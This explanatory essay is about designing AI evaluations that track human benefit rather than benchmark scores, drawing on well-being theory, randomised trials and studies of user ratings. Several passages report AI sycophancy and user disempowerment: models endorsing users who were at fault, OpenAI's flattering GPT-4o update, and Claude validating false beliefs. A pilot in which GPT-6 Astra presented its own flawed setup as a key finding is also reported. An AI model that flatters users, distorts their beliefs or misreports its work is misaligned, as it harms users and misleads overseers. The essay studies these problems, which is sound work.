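# Designing AI evaluation metrics that track human benefit rather than task success

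## Why task success is not the same as benefit

People use AI evaluations to judge how well an AI system performs, often before they release, buy or regulate it. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model gets credit when its answer exactly matches the correct one. Scores like this measure task success, which is whether the output meets the task's stated criterion, regardless of what happens to the user afterwards. Benefit is how much better a person's life or abilities are than they would have been without the AI.

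A chatbot can complete a pupil's homework without benefiting the pupil. Suppose a chatbot solves twenty word problems, the pupil copies out the solutions, and the teacher marks them all correct. On a benchmark made of those problems, the chatbot would score 100%. But the teacher set the problems as practice, which the pupil did not get. A chatbot that offered a hint and then waited would have scored lower if graded by exact match, but might well have left the pupil better off. When scoring models, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) counts guiding a student towards an independent solution as beneficial, and doing the task for the student without any instruction as detrimental.

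*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) offers only thin evidence of how often pupils complete homework with AI without learning from it. It cites a rise in completed take-home assignments after ChatGPT appeared, along with teachers' and researchers' concern that the gains do not carry over to work in class. It also cites observations of beginning programmers who changed their code to fit an assistant's suggestions, or followed wrong suggestions and spent a long time on fruitless debugging. This evidence makes the problem plausible, but measuring how much the students had failed to learn would require a later test without the AI.

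An evaluator who wanted to know more about that Monday could measure four things:

- the output, by checking whether the twenty answers are right;
- the pupil's approval, by asking for a rating, which would probably be high;
- the pupil's behaviour, such as time spent, copying, or a return to the chatbot on Tuesday;
- the change in the pupil's life or abilities, by setting a fresh problem in class with the chatbot switched off.

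A computer can check the answers in seconds, while the class test takes weeks and needs a comparison group. This is a large part of why evaluators so often measure only the output. Tests of how a model treats its user, such as whether it gives a hint or the full answer, also measure only output, because their scores don't include effects on real users.

### The basic terms

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what we care about. Homework marks are a proxy for mathematical skill. They were a fairly good one when pupils worked alone, but pupils who use a chatbot can get the same marks whether or not they have the skill.

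Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives an example from AI. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its question writers chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these benchmarks would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, where language models struggle. The score therefore measures a real ability, but a narrower one than "mathematical reasoning".

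The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the AI, or with a different one. Invented numbers show why it matters. Suppose that a class averages 40 points on a test in September and then uses an AI tutor all term. In December the pupils average 80 with the tutor open and 55 with it closed. Mondal and Bhardwaj define the usefulness of a system as a subtraction,

*U = C*(after) − *C*(before),

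where *C* is a list of indicators of what a person can do towards some goal. They let the evaluator choose the "before" term. Taking the pupils' unassisted score in December gives 80 − 55 = 25, the help that the tutor provides while it is there. Taking the September score gives 55 − 40 = 15, the growth in the pupils' own ability.

The distinction is useful, but the 15-point gain does not yet show a benefit, although Mondal and Bhardwaj describe their quantity as counterfactual. Pupils would have learned something that term without the tutor. If similar pupils without it went from 40 to 60, the tutor's users ended 5 points behind where they would have been. The measured effect of the live help also falls, from 25 points to 20, when the tutor's users are compared with pupils who never had it.

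The evaluator needs a way to estimate the figure of 60. Pupils who chose the tutor may have differed from the others in motivation or money from the start, so comparing the two groups can overstate or understate the tutor's effect. A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. The evaluator can then attribute later differences to the condition, within a margin of error that shrinks as the groups grow.

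Trials often report an effect size, which is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation on the December test is 10 points, the tutor's effect on unassisted skill is −5/10, or −0.5. This conversion lets readers compare results from a test marked out of 100 with results from one marked out of 20, but someone still has to judge whether half a standard deviation matters to anybody.

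Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people make it a target. If a school district buys whichever tutor yields the most completed homework, vendors have a reason to build tutors that do the homework for students. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares training AI for a benchmark to a high school teaching to the SAT.

### The precedent of economic output

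Economists met this problem long before AI. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces, began as a measure of changes in the scale of economic activity. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, describes how it slowly became a proxy for well-being, with policymakers using it to allocate resources, international organisations using it to group countries, and the press and the public treating it as shorthand for progress. Simon Kuznets, who helped develop national income accounting, had warned that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". In 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi called for shifting emphasis from measuring production to measuring people's well-being, and for attention to whether it was sustainable.

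None of this was an argument for abandoning GDP. The UN group says growth has contributed indirectly to longer lives, lower infant mortality and more schooling. It also says the Industrial Revolution eventually raised average incomes but brought decades of stagnant living standards for many, and it calls judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone "myopic".

Benchmark scores, like GDP, measure production but have come to be used as measures of welfare. People adopted them for this purpose because they already existed and were compact and easy to compare. Both do carry some information about welfare. For example, a model that gets medical facts wrong will seldom help a patient.

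The analogy between task success and economic growth is weaker when it comes to who does the measuring. A national statistical office that works as it should publishes on schedule whether or not ministers like the figures, and tries to cover the whole population, including people who haven't gained from growth. The vendor of an AI product runs many of the tests itself, decides which results to publish, and knows most about the people who still use the product. Its figures leave out people who gave up on the product and outsiders affected by it, such as the classmates of a pupil who copies from it. But a vendor can run an experiment that is impossible with economic growth, by switching a feature on for a random half of its users and following both halves.

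### Three ways a good score can mislead

Mondal and Bhardwaj, of the University of Maryland, argue in their May 2026 paper that benchmark results and real usefulness diverge in three recurring ways. They draw on cases from education, healthcare, software and law.

*Proxy displacement* happens when evaluators treat a convenient metric as a valid measure of something more complex, without evidence that it is valid. For example, developers commonly rate coding models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempted programs passes a set of tests. These tests mostly check that a program does what it should, and seldom that an attacker cannot make it do something else. In one study that Mondal and Bhardwaj cite, about 40% of the completions by GitHub's assistant Copilot contained a recognised type of security weakness. The study used an early version of Copilot, so the 40% figure can't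 be applied to current assistants, but even a stronger model's pass@k score won't show whether its programs contain weaknesses that the tests don't check for.

*Temporal collapse* is the mistake of reading short-term or AI-assisted performance as a lasting gain. The chatbot Woebot, which delivers exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, reduced users' symptoms over two to three weeks. Systematic reviews of mental-health chatbots found only weak and inconsistent evidence of a clinically meaningful benefit at longer follow-up. The early gains may fade, or too few studies may have followed users for long enough to tell, so a vendor who quotes only the early result has not shown that the benefit lasts.

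In *distributional concealment*, a good average hides serious failures for particular groups. American health systems used an algorithm that predicted patients' future costs to select patients for extra care. Its cost predictions were accurate enough on average, but when it gave a Black and a White patient equal scores, the Black patient was typically sicker, with 26.3% more chronic illnesses on average. Without the bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of the people it enrolled automatically, rather than 17.7%. The categories overlap in this case because the harm began with a bad proxy (cost in place of need), and Mondal and Bhardwaj list it under both.

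Mondal and Bhardwaj chose cases with a visible gap between task success and benefit, so their collection shows that these failures occur in several fields but not how common they are. Their more lasting contribution is their reply to the objection that better benchmarks would solve the problem. They welcome harder tests and tests that models cannot have seen in training, but point out that a harder test of cost still doesn't measure health need, and that a test taken at a single moment cannot show how a person's abilities develop. They call benchmark performance necessary but not sufficient evidence of usefulness wherever the consequences matter. "Necessary" seems too strong, because a tutor that deliberately withholds the answer fails the homework task but can still help the student learn.

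### What current benchmarks establish

Bean and colleagues examined more broadly how carefully researchers build benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and selected the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine specialists then coded each paper's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

Most of the papers (78.2%) define what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concern concepts on which researchers disagree, such as "harmlessness". Fewer papers (53.4%) present any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compare their results with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when they compare results, so in most cases a reader cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is real or due to noise. Fewer than one benchmark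 in ten consists of complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the review does not cover companies' private tests or anything from 2025 onwards. Bean and colleagues also looked only at whether a score represents the ability that its makers name. That ability belongs to the model, so a benchmark could satisfy all their recommendations without measuring what happened to any user.

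Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has come closer to testing practical use by giving models its own staff's work. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded their work by the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100% meant that it could hand the task over to the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% each.

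Hong and colleagues count 65% of the pieces of work as failures, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back each of them if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, Astra set such a low text limit for the models it was studying that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

The two leaders were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. The index agreed with the office work on how the two compared, but topping the index does not mean that a model is good enough for the job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's work, and none met the employee standard, including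 the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the index.

Lee's breakdown of the earlier pair suggests one reason the index is only a rough guide to any particular job. Astra scored higher in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering (167 to 164), and the overall number does not reflect the mix of skills an employer needs. Epoch is only one workplace, however, and its set of tasks is small. It also drops tasks that models have mastered, as it did with basic chart-making, so its averages do not show what share of its work AI could take over.

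The work tasks are more realistic than most benchmarks, but Epoch still grades the output. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could delegate the task. Epoch would have to study its staff to learn whether the people who used to do the task kept their skills or liked their jobs better afterwards.

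## Deciding whose benefit counts and what it consists of

Before choosing a test, an evaluator has to decide who might gain or lose from an AI system and what counts as a gain. Teams often leave this decision unstated, although it can determine which of two products is rated higher.

Suppose a university plans to offer an AI study assistant to the 1,200 students on its introductory statistics course, and a vendor sells two versions. Version A replies to a question with a complete worked solution. Version B asks the student for an attempt, gives hints, and shows the solution only after two attempts. Students may use AI for the weekly problem sets but not in the final exam. Both versions run on the same language model, so a benchmark of that model cannot distinguish them, and a test that graded only the first reply would favour A. Which version is better for the students depends on what counts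 as a benefit to them.

### Three accounts of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows a now standard division of theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. An evaluator who took this view would record students' moods while they studied and for months afterwards, because a miserable exam week can outweigh the pleasure of a relaxed evening. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you lay plugged in and unaware of it. Many people would refuse, apparently because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. Hedonists can reply that this intuition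 is useful, because people who value activities for their own sake tend to enjoy life more.

Desire theories hold that people are better off when they get what they want. Economists came to prefer this view because pleasure is hard to measure and compare, whereas choices seem to reveal preferences. The evaluator would find out what students want from the course and whether they get it. But satisfying some desires doesn't make people better off. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy for free. Counting satisfied desires would make the addiction look like a benefit. Desire theorists therefore give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, or to what they would want if they knew the facts.

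Parfit's case matters because AI products can create the desires they then satisfy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes platforms that learn which emotional states keep people engaged, or that make leaving psychologically difficult. Satisfying a preference the platform induced is different from serving a commitment the user has thought about, endorses and remains free to revise.

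Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. An evaluator using this view would test what students know and track changes in their friendships. Critics call such lists elitist. One compromise is to count an item only when the person also enjoys or wants it.

The accounts disagree about two imaginary students. Amira wants to become an epidemiologist. She enjoys version A, gets high homework marks and believes that she is learning statistics, but she can't solve a problem alone. A hedonist could call her term a success so far, but a desire theorist could not, because she wants the skill and only believes she has it. Ben needs the credit to graduate, finds statistics tedious and will never use it again. Version A saves him time and boredom, and he understands what he gives up by using it. If he still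 passes the exam, he also gets what he wants. Only someone who puts knowledge on an objective list would say that version B is better for him.

*Life Satisfaction Theories*, a working paper on the Happier Lives Institute's site, argues that judging a life by the person's satisfaction with it amounts to a desire theory about the life as a whole. A team that asks only about life satisfaction has arguably chosen that account of benefit without discussing it.

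### Frameworks an evaluator can work with

Evaluators can start without settling the philosophical dispute over what benefit is, because several frameworks list dimensions that matter on more than one account of it. Each framework highlights something the others can miss.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed the capability approach as an alternative to judging people's lives by their resources or their happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) defines a functioning as something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, and a capability as the real opportunity to achieve it. Someone who is fasting and someone who has no food may both go hungry, but only the first has the capability to eat. Conversion factors determine how much a resource helps a particular person. A bicycle gives mobility to someone who can ride and lives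 near decent roads, but it is of little use to someone with a physical impairment or to a woman living where custom forbids women to cycle.

An AI licence, like the bicycle, benefits people differently depending on their circumstances. Version B may help a student with free evenings and fluent English far more than one who reads the hints slowly after a late shift. Sen's approach also requires evaluators to look at combinations of opportunities. A single parent may be able to hold a job or care for the children at home, but not both. If version B adds four hours to each problem set, a student who works evenings may have to choose between learning statistics and paying the rent, and evaluators would not see that conflict from an exam score alone.

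Sen also gives a reason not to rely on satisfaction. People who live in deprivation may lower their expectations to cope, so a small improvement can please them greatly while leaving them badly off. A student who has always failed mathematics might be delighted with an assistant that a confident classmate would find useless.

Capabilities are harder to observe than functionings. An exam records what a student did on one morning, and the evaluator has to infer what the student could do on other occasions.

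Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, focuses on autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with other people). *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking short-term changes in these three as proxies for later well-being. This could give evaluators results quickly, since a student's sense of competence can change within a week. But Amira feels competent, so an evaluator would need to check that feeling against her unassisted work. The paper also doesn't show that the proxies predict how AI users fare later.

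Tyler VanderWeele's account of flourishing, which Laukkonen and colleagues also draw on, is broader. It includes physical and mental health, life satisfaction, a sense of purpose, good character and close relationships. A single statistics course probably won't measurably change most of these, but evaluators can still use the list to look for side effects, such as lost sleep or a study group that stops meeting. For a companion chatbot that people talk to every night, close relationships would be among the main outcomes.

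*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) considers how AI's effects on well-being may change over time. It divides well-being into cognitive capacity, social health, affective well-being, and identity and agency, and compares the immediate value of AI with possible long-term harms in each. For example, a companion chatbot may relieve loneliness tonight but, over months, make its user less tolerant of friction in human relationships. The studies behind these comparisons vary in strength, so the comparisons are more useful as hypotheses than as forecasts. Applying this approach to the study assistant, an evaluator would measure both the relief of finishing a problem set and the skill that remains afterwards.

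### Situational disempowerment

All these frameworks take some position on what a good life contains. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, leave most of that content to the user. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that

- the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- the person's value judgments are inauthentic, meaning that they don't reflect the person's own values;
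- the person's actions are misaligned with those values.

An interaction with an AI is disempowering to the extent that it moves the user in any of these directions. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean guiding principles that hold across situations, rather than passing preferences.

The example given for this definition is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, which distorts a belief. It might pressure someone who cares about the forest into ranking economic needs above it, which distorts a value judgment. Or the person might see the facts clearly and value the forest, but ask the AI to draft a public comment and get one that fails to express this position. The definition would apply equally if the AI pushed a supporter of the development towards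 conservation.

Losing a skill is not enough to meet the definition. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Deferring to someone else's guidance is not enough either, since people often do so for good reasons. By this definition, version A of the study assistant disempowers Amira, because she has a false belief about her own ability and acts against her aim of becoming an epidemiologist. It doesn't disempower Ben, even if he learns no statistics, because he knows what he is giving up.

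Using the definition still means treating accuracy and authenticity as important, even for a person who would be happier deceived. It also covers only part of well-being. Sharma and colleagues note that someone can understand their situation, act on a wish for close friendships and still be lonely because their friends live far away. An evaluator could therefore use the definition to detect one kind of harm, but would need other measures to tell whether an AI had made anyone's life better.

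Transcripts seldom show what a user truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, which was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They looked separately for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as expressions of regret.

### The charge of paternalism

Anyone who measures students' long-term interests has to decide what those interests are, and the students may disagree. An adult who asks version B for a solution and gets a hint has some reason to feel patronised. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call this concern real, though they want AI companies to offer a mode optimised for long-term well-being. Laukkonen and colleagues ask who has the standing to define flourishing: individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions.

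Part of the objection rests on confusing measuring with interfering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. Someone can believe that knowledge would be good for Ben whatever he wants and still believe that nobody may impose it on him. The university could measure unassisted skill under both versions, publish the results and let students choose. The objection does apply when the vendor trains the assistant to raise that measure, or when the university uses it to withdraw version A, because students then have to live by somebody else's standard. But a company that declines to measure long-term effects and trains a model on users' immediate approval has also chosen a standard, and few of those users have agreed to it.

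One reply is to let users judge for themselves, after reflection and with better information. The evaluator could show Amira her score on an unassisted test and then ask whether she would choose version A again. This respects her aims and corrects the belief that misled her. It works less well when users don't accept the correction. Sharma and colleagues found people who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated still held those beliefs. An evaluator who relied on regret would miss these cases, so factual accuracy needs to be checked independently of the user's verdict.

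Anderson and colleagues rely more on consent. They would let users choose between a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. The coach would explain its pushback in terms of the user's own stated goals, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. Here Ben picks the concierge, Amira picks the coach, and the evaluator judges each mode by what its users asked for. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and they want those choices audited too. Letting students choose also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because those who ask for a coach are probably keener than the rest. The university could randomly assign versions among students who have agreed to either, although the result might not hold for those who refused.

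The remaining disagreement is about standards that vary between cultures and people. Laukkonen and colleagues want systems that can represent several conceptions of a good life, with users and communities deciding which goals to pursue. An evaluation would then report skill, free time and mood separately, so that Amira and Ben can each judge the results by their own priorities. The university may still have to buy one version for everybody, but it could see from the separate results which students' priorities it would be overriding.

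### Listing the people affected

The discussion so far has covered only the students who use the assistant. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose that evaluators begin by mapping everyone whose outcomes matter and what each group is trying to achieve, in the short and long term. They illustrate this with a fictional coding assistant that a company might give to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that it passes 89% of coding tests and speeds up work by 32%. The map separates senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers and the people who will use the software. In the made-up results, the assistant benefits senior engineers (+0.4) but harms junior engineers (−0.3) and security review (−0.5), differences that a single figure for "the developer" would hide.

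A map for the study assistant might look like this.

| People | Did they choose the assistant? | Near goal | Distant goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who use it | Yes, though deadlines may press them | Finish this week's problems | Pass the exam and use statistics later |
| Students who avoid it | No | Get fair marks and find study partners | Hold a degree that employers trust |
| Teachers | No, the university chose it | See what students have understood | Produce competent graduates |
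| Students' families | No | Have time together in the evening | See the student graduate |
| People who rely on graduates' work | No | None yet | Get sound analysis |

An evaluator can fill in such a table by asking who receives the AI's output, who competes with the user, and who used to do the work or help with it. Most of these people never chose the system, and Anderson and colleagues observe that developers who optimise for the current user's satisfaction mostly do not see the effects on them. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude applied the labels "toxic" or "narcissistic" to people whom users had described, and told the users what to do about the relationship, so a partner or parent could lose a relationship because of a chatbot they had never used.

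The charge of paternalism has little force here, because paternalism overrides a person's authority over their own life, and Ben has no such authority over what his classmates' degrees are worth. Evaluators still have to end the list somewhere, and two evaluators may end it in different places. Mondal and Bhardwaj answer the complaint that this makes the method subjective by arguing that benchmark designers make the same choices without stating them. They propose that evaluators register the map before launch so that others can see who was left out.

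### Writing benefit as a difference

With the people and goals listed, an evaluator can say exactly what to estimate. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe what a person *u* can do towards a goal *G*, in a setting *D* and at a time *t*, as a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers:

*C*(*u, G, D, t*) = (*I*₁, *I*₂, …, *I*ₖ).

Each *I* is one indicator, such as retention, safety or the quality of decisions. Mondal and Bhardwaj's subtraction, *U* = *C*(after) − *C*(before), applies to each indicator separately, so a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another. An evaluator who also cares about experience can add mood or free time to the list.

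Suppose the university tracks how many of 20 problems students solve without AI, and what share of their own mistakes they catch. These invented averages are for three groups that started the term at the same level.

| | Problems solved alone | Own mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| All groups, start of term | 6 | 40% |
| Version A, end of term | 11 | 45% |
| Version B, end of term | 14 | 60% |
| Neither version, end of term | 12 | 55% |

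For version A, the before-and-after difference is +5 problems and +5 percentage points, but the group with neither version improved more over the same term. Dropouts can also flatter a before-and-after figure, because the average rises when weaker students leave, even if nobody has learned anything. Benefit is therefore better written as

*B* = *C*(with the AI) − *C*(without the AI),

where both terms refer to the same people at the same time. Version A's effect becomes −1 problem and −10 points, and version B's becomes +2 problems and +5 points.

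Nobody can observe Amira's outcome both with and without version A, because she either had it that term or did not. A randomised trial compares group averages instead, which estimates the average effect for a group but not the effect on Amira. To find out whether students with evening jobs fare worse, the university has to recruit enough of them to compare.

Live help, measured by subtracting a user's unassisted score from their assisted score at the same date, can appear to increase because the user has become less able. If students solve 19 problems with version A open and 11 with it closed, the measured help is 8 problems. If heavier reliance cut their unassisted score to 7 while their assisted score stayed at 19, the measured help would rise to 12, although the assistant had not improved.

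The evaluator must also specify what "without the AI" means. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, which suggests that many students who don't get the assistant will use another chatbot. Comparing version B's users with students who don't get the assistant, whatever else they use, shows what the university would gain by buying version B. That may differ from the gain over using no AI at all. Students also share answers with one another, which can spread the assistant's effects to the comparison group. Randomly assigning whole seminar groups reduces this spillover. It also lets the evaluator estimate effects on students who never open the assistant, by comparing those whose classmates had it with those whose classmates did not.

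## Why user ratings and continued use can mislead

The vendor of the university's study assistant already records which answers students gave a thumbs-up, which answer they picked when shown two, how long they stayed and whether they came back the next day. The first two are ratings, and the others measure engagement, which is how much people use a product. All four cost almost nothing to collect. Developers also train models on ratings, so if students approve of answers that don't help them, the assistant can learn to give more answers like those.

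### How a rating becomes a reward

Suppose 100 students see a full worked solution and a hint side by side, and 70 of them prefer the solution. The developer collects many such choices and uses them to train a second model, called a preference model, which gives every answer a score *r*. It adjusts the scores until the differences between them predict the choices, usually by the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

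A 70% preference for the solution corresponds to a score difference of about 0.85 in its favour. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. After enough rounds, the assistant gives full solutions to students who would have done better with a hint.

The score depends only on the question and the answer, and the students chose right after reading both, so their results in the June exam can't affect it. Two answers that please students equally earn the same reward, even if only one leaves students able to solve the next problem. Whether training on approval helps or harms students therefore depends on whether the answers they like also benefit them.

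Rewarding the exam result instead is difficult because a student may exchange 300 messages with the assistant during the term and receive one mark, which also depends on lectures, sleep and friends. Working out which messages deserve credit is called the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues argue that because feedback gets sparser and noisier over longer periods, training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. Usage-based pricing and retention targets also encourage this. Denton and colleagues call the resulting reliance on momentary preferences "alignment myopia", though they do not think it is the only cause of long-term harm.

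Ratings are also only part of the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety, adherence to the company's written rules and whether users like an answer as reward signals. The weights on these signals shape the resulting model, so how short-sighted it becomes has to be measured.

### Approval of conversations that could do harm

Sharma and colleagues studied what users approve of in practice, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger model graded the rest on a four-level scale, from none to severe, for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's, though this is a lenient test with only four levels.

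The most common kind of severe potential was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Because software development made up about 40% of use, it pulls down the average over all conversations and obscures the higher rates elsewhere.

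To measure user approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, because those signs often included regret. Ratings seem to reflect only the harm that users notice before the conversation ends.

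These ratings are limited evidence. Each covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show how the same user would have rated a more candid reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and the mix of people who rate may change over time. The share of rated conversations with such potential rose over the year, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the willingness to confide in a chatbot had changed.

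They also offer a rival explanation for the high approval, that some people have a robust desire to defer. Someone worn out by a family quarrel may want to be told what to write, and may still be glad of it a month later. In that case the approval is not short-sighted. A rating given on the day cannot separate the two explanations, but asking the same people again after they have lived with the consequences could. The wish to defer is a weaker defence for beliefs, since people who defer to an adviser about facts usually want the adviser to be right.

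Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would reward disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into, for example, confirming a dubious belief or making a personal decision for the user, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then selected its top-rated answer from larger and larger batches, which imitates stronger and stronger training. If the model favoured disempowering answers, as users did in the thumbs data, the share of them among the selected answers should have risen, but it barely changed. The model's ratings were noisy, which could have hidden a modest effect. The result is still evidence against the view that preference training always makes models worse in this respect, and it supports the milder claim that such training does not reliably remove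 the problem.

### What flattery does to judgment

Ratings from real conversations cannot show that agreeing with users causes both the approval and the harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by experiment. Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery, and the study focused on models that endorse what a user has done.

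The researchers first measured how often 11 AI models affirm users. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including deceit and forged signatures, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than humans, is best read as percentage points, because the human baseline for the Reddit posts is zero and a ratio to zero is undefined. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, so current systems may score differently.

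Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a flattering or a critical chatbot. The table shows how the flattered groups differed from the others.

| | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Live chat about a real conflict |
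|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to come back for similar advice. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it, but the flattery still influenced them just as much.

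The experiments had no neutral condition, since participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. They compare two kinds of AI advice, so they cannot show whether a flattered user ended up worse off than someone who asked nobody. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right and had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are stronger on this point because outsiders had already judged them. All the outcomes were intentions that participants stated on the day, so trials that follow people for days or weeks are needed to learn what happens to the relationships.

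Because people were randomly assigned to the chatbots, we can conclude that flattery both raised the ratings and made people less willing to repair a quarrel. A company that chose between these two chatbots by user rating would have picked the flattering one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It had narrowed many candidates down to a handful, which it compared in A/B tests, where a company gives different versions to different groups of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the standout was a version staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

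The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH, a new version of the chatbot, was off. It flattered users extravagantly and was too eager to keep the conversation going. But OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good. It released HH on 24 and 25 April. Users soon complained that it praised everything, including a mock proposal for a "soggy cereal cafe". OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday and began restoring the previous version the next day.

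The GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company first explained, in a statement reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode is only moderate evidence about the effect of training on thumbs ratings alone. It is better evidence about the risk of using ratings and return visits to choose which version to release, since the version that OpenAI withdrew within days had scored better on both.

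User feedback arguably worked when complaints got HH withdrawn, but HH was the crudest case. The version that replaced it was also too flattering, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but it had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. Wall Street Journal passages quoted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* describe how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the head-to-head choices that ChatGPT offered users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning, so users had been rewarding something other than better science or reasoning.

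In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users said they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. The warning linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at perhaps 100,000 people. They may have kept using it because it was doing them good or because they had come to depend on it, and usage logs would look the same in both cases.

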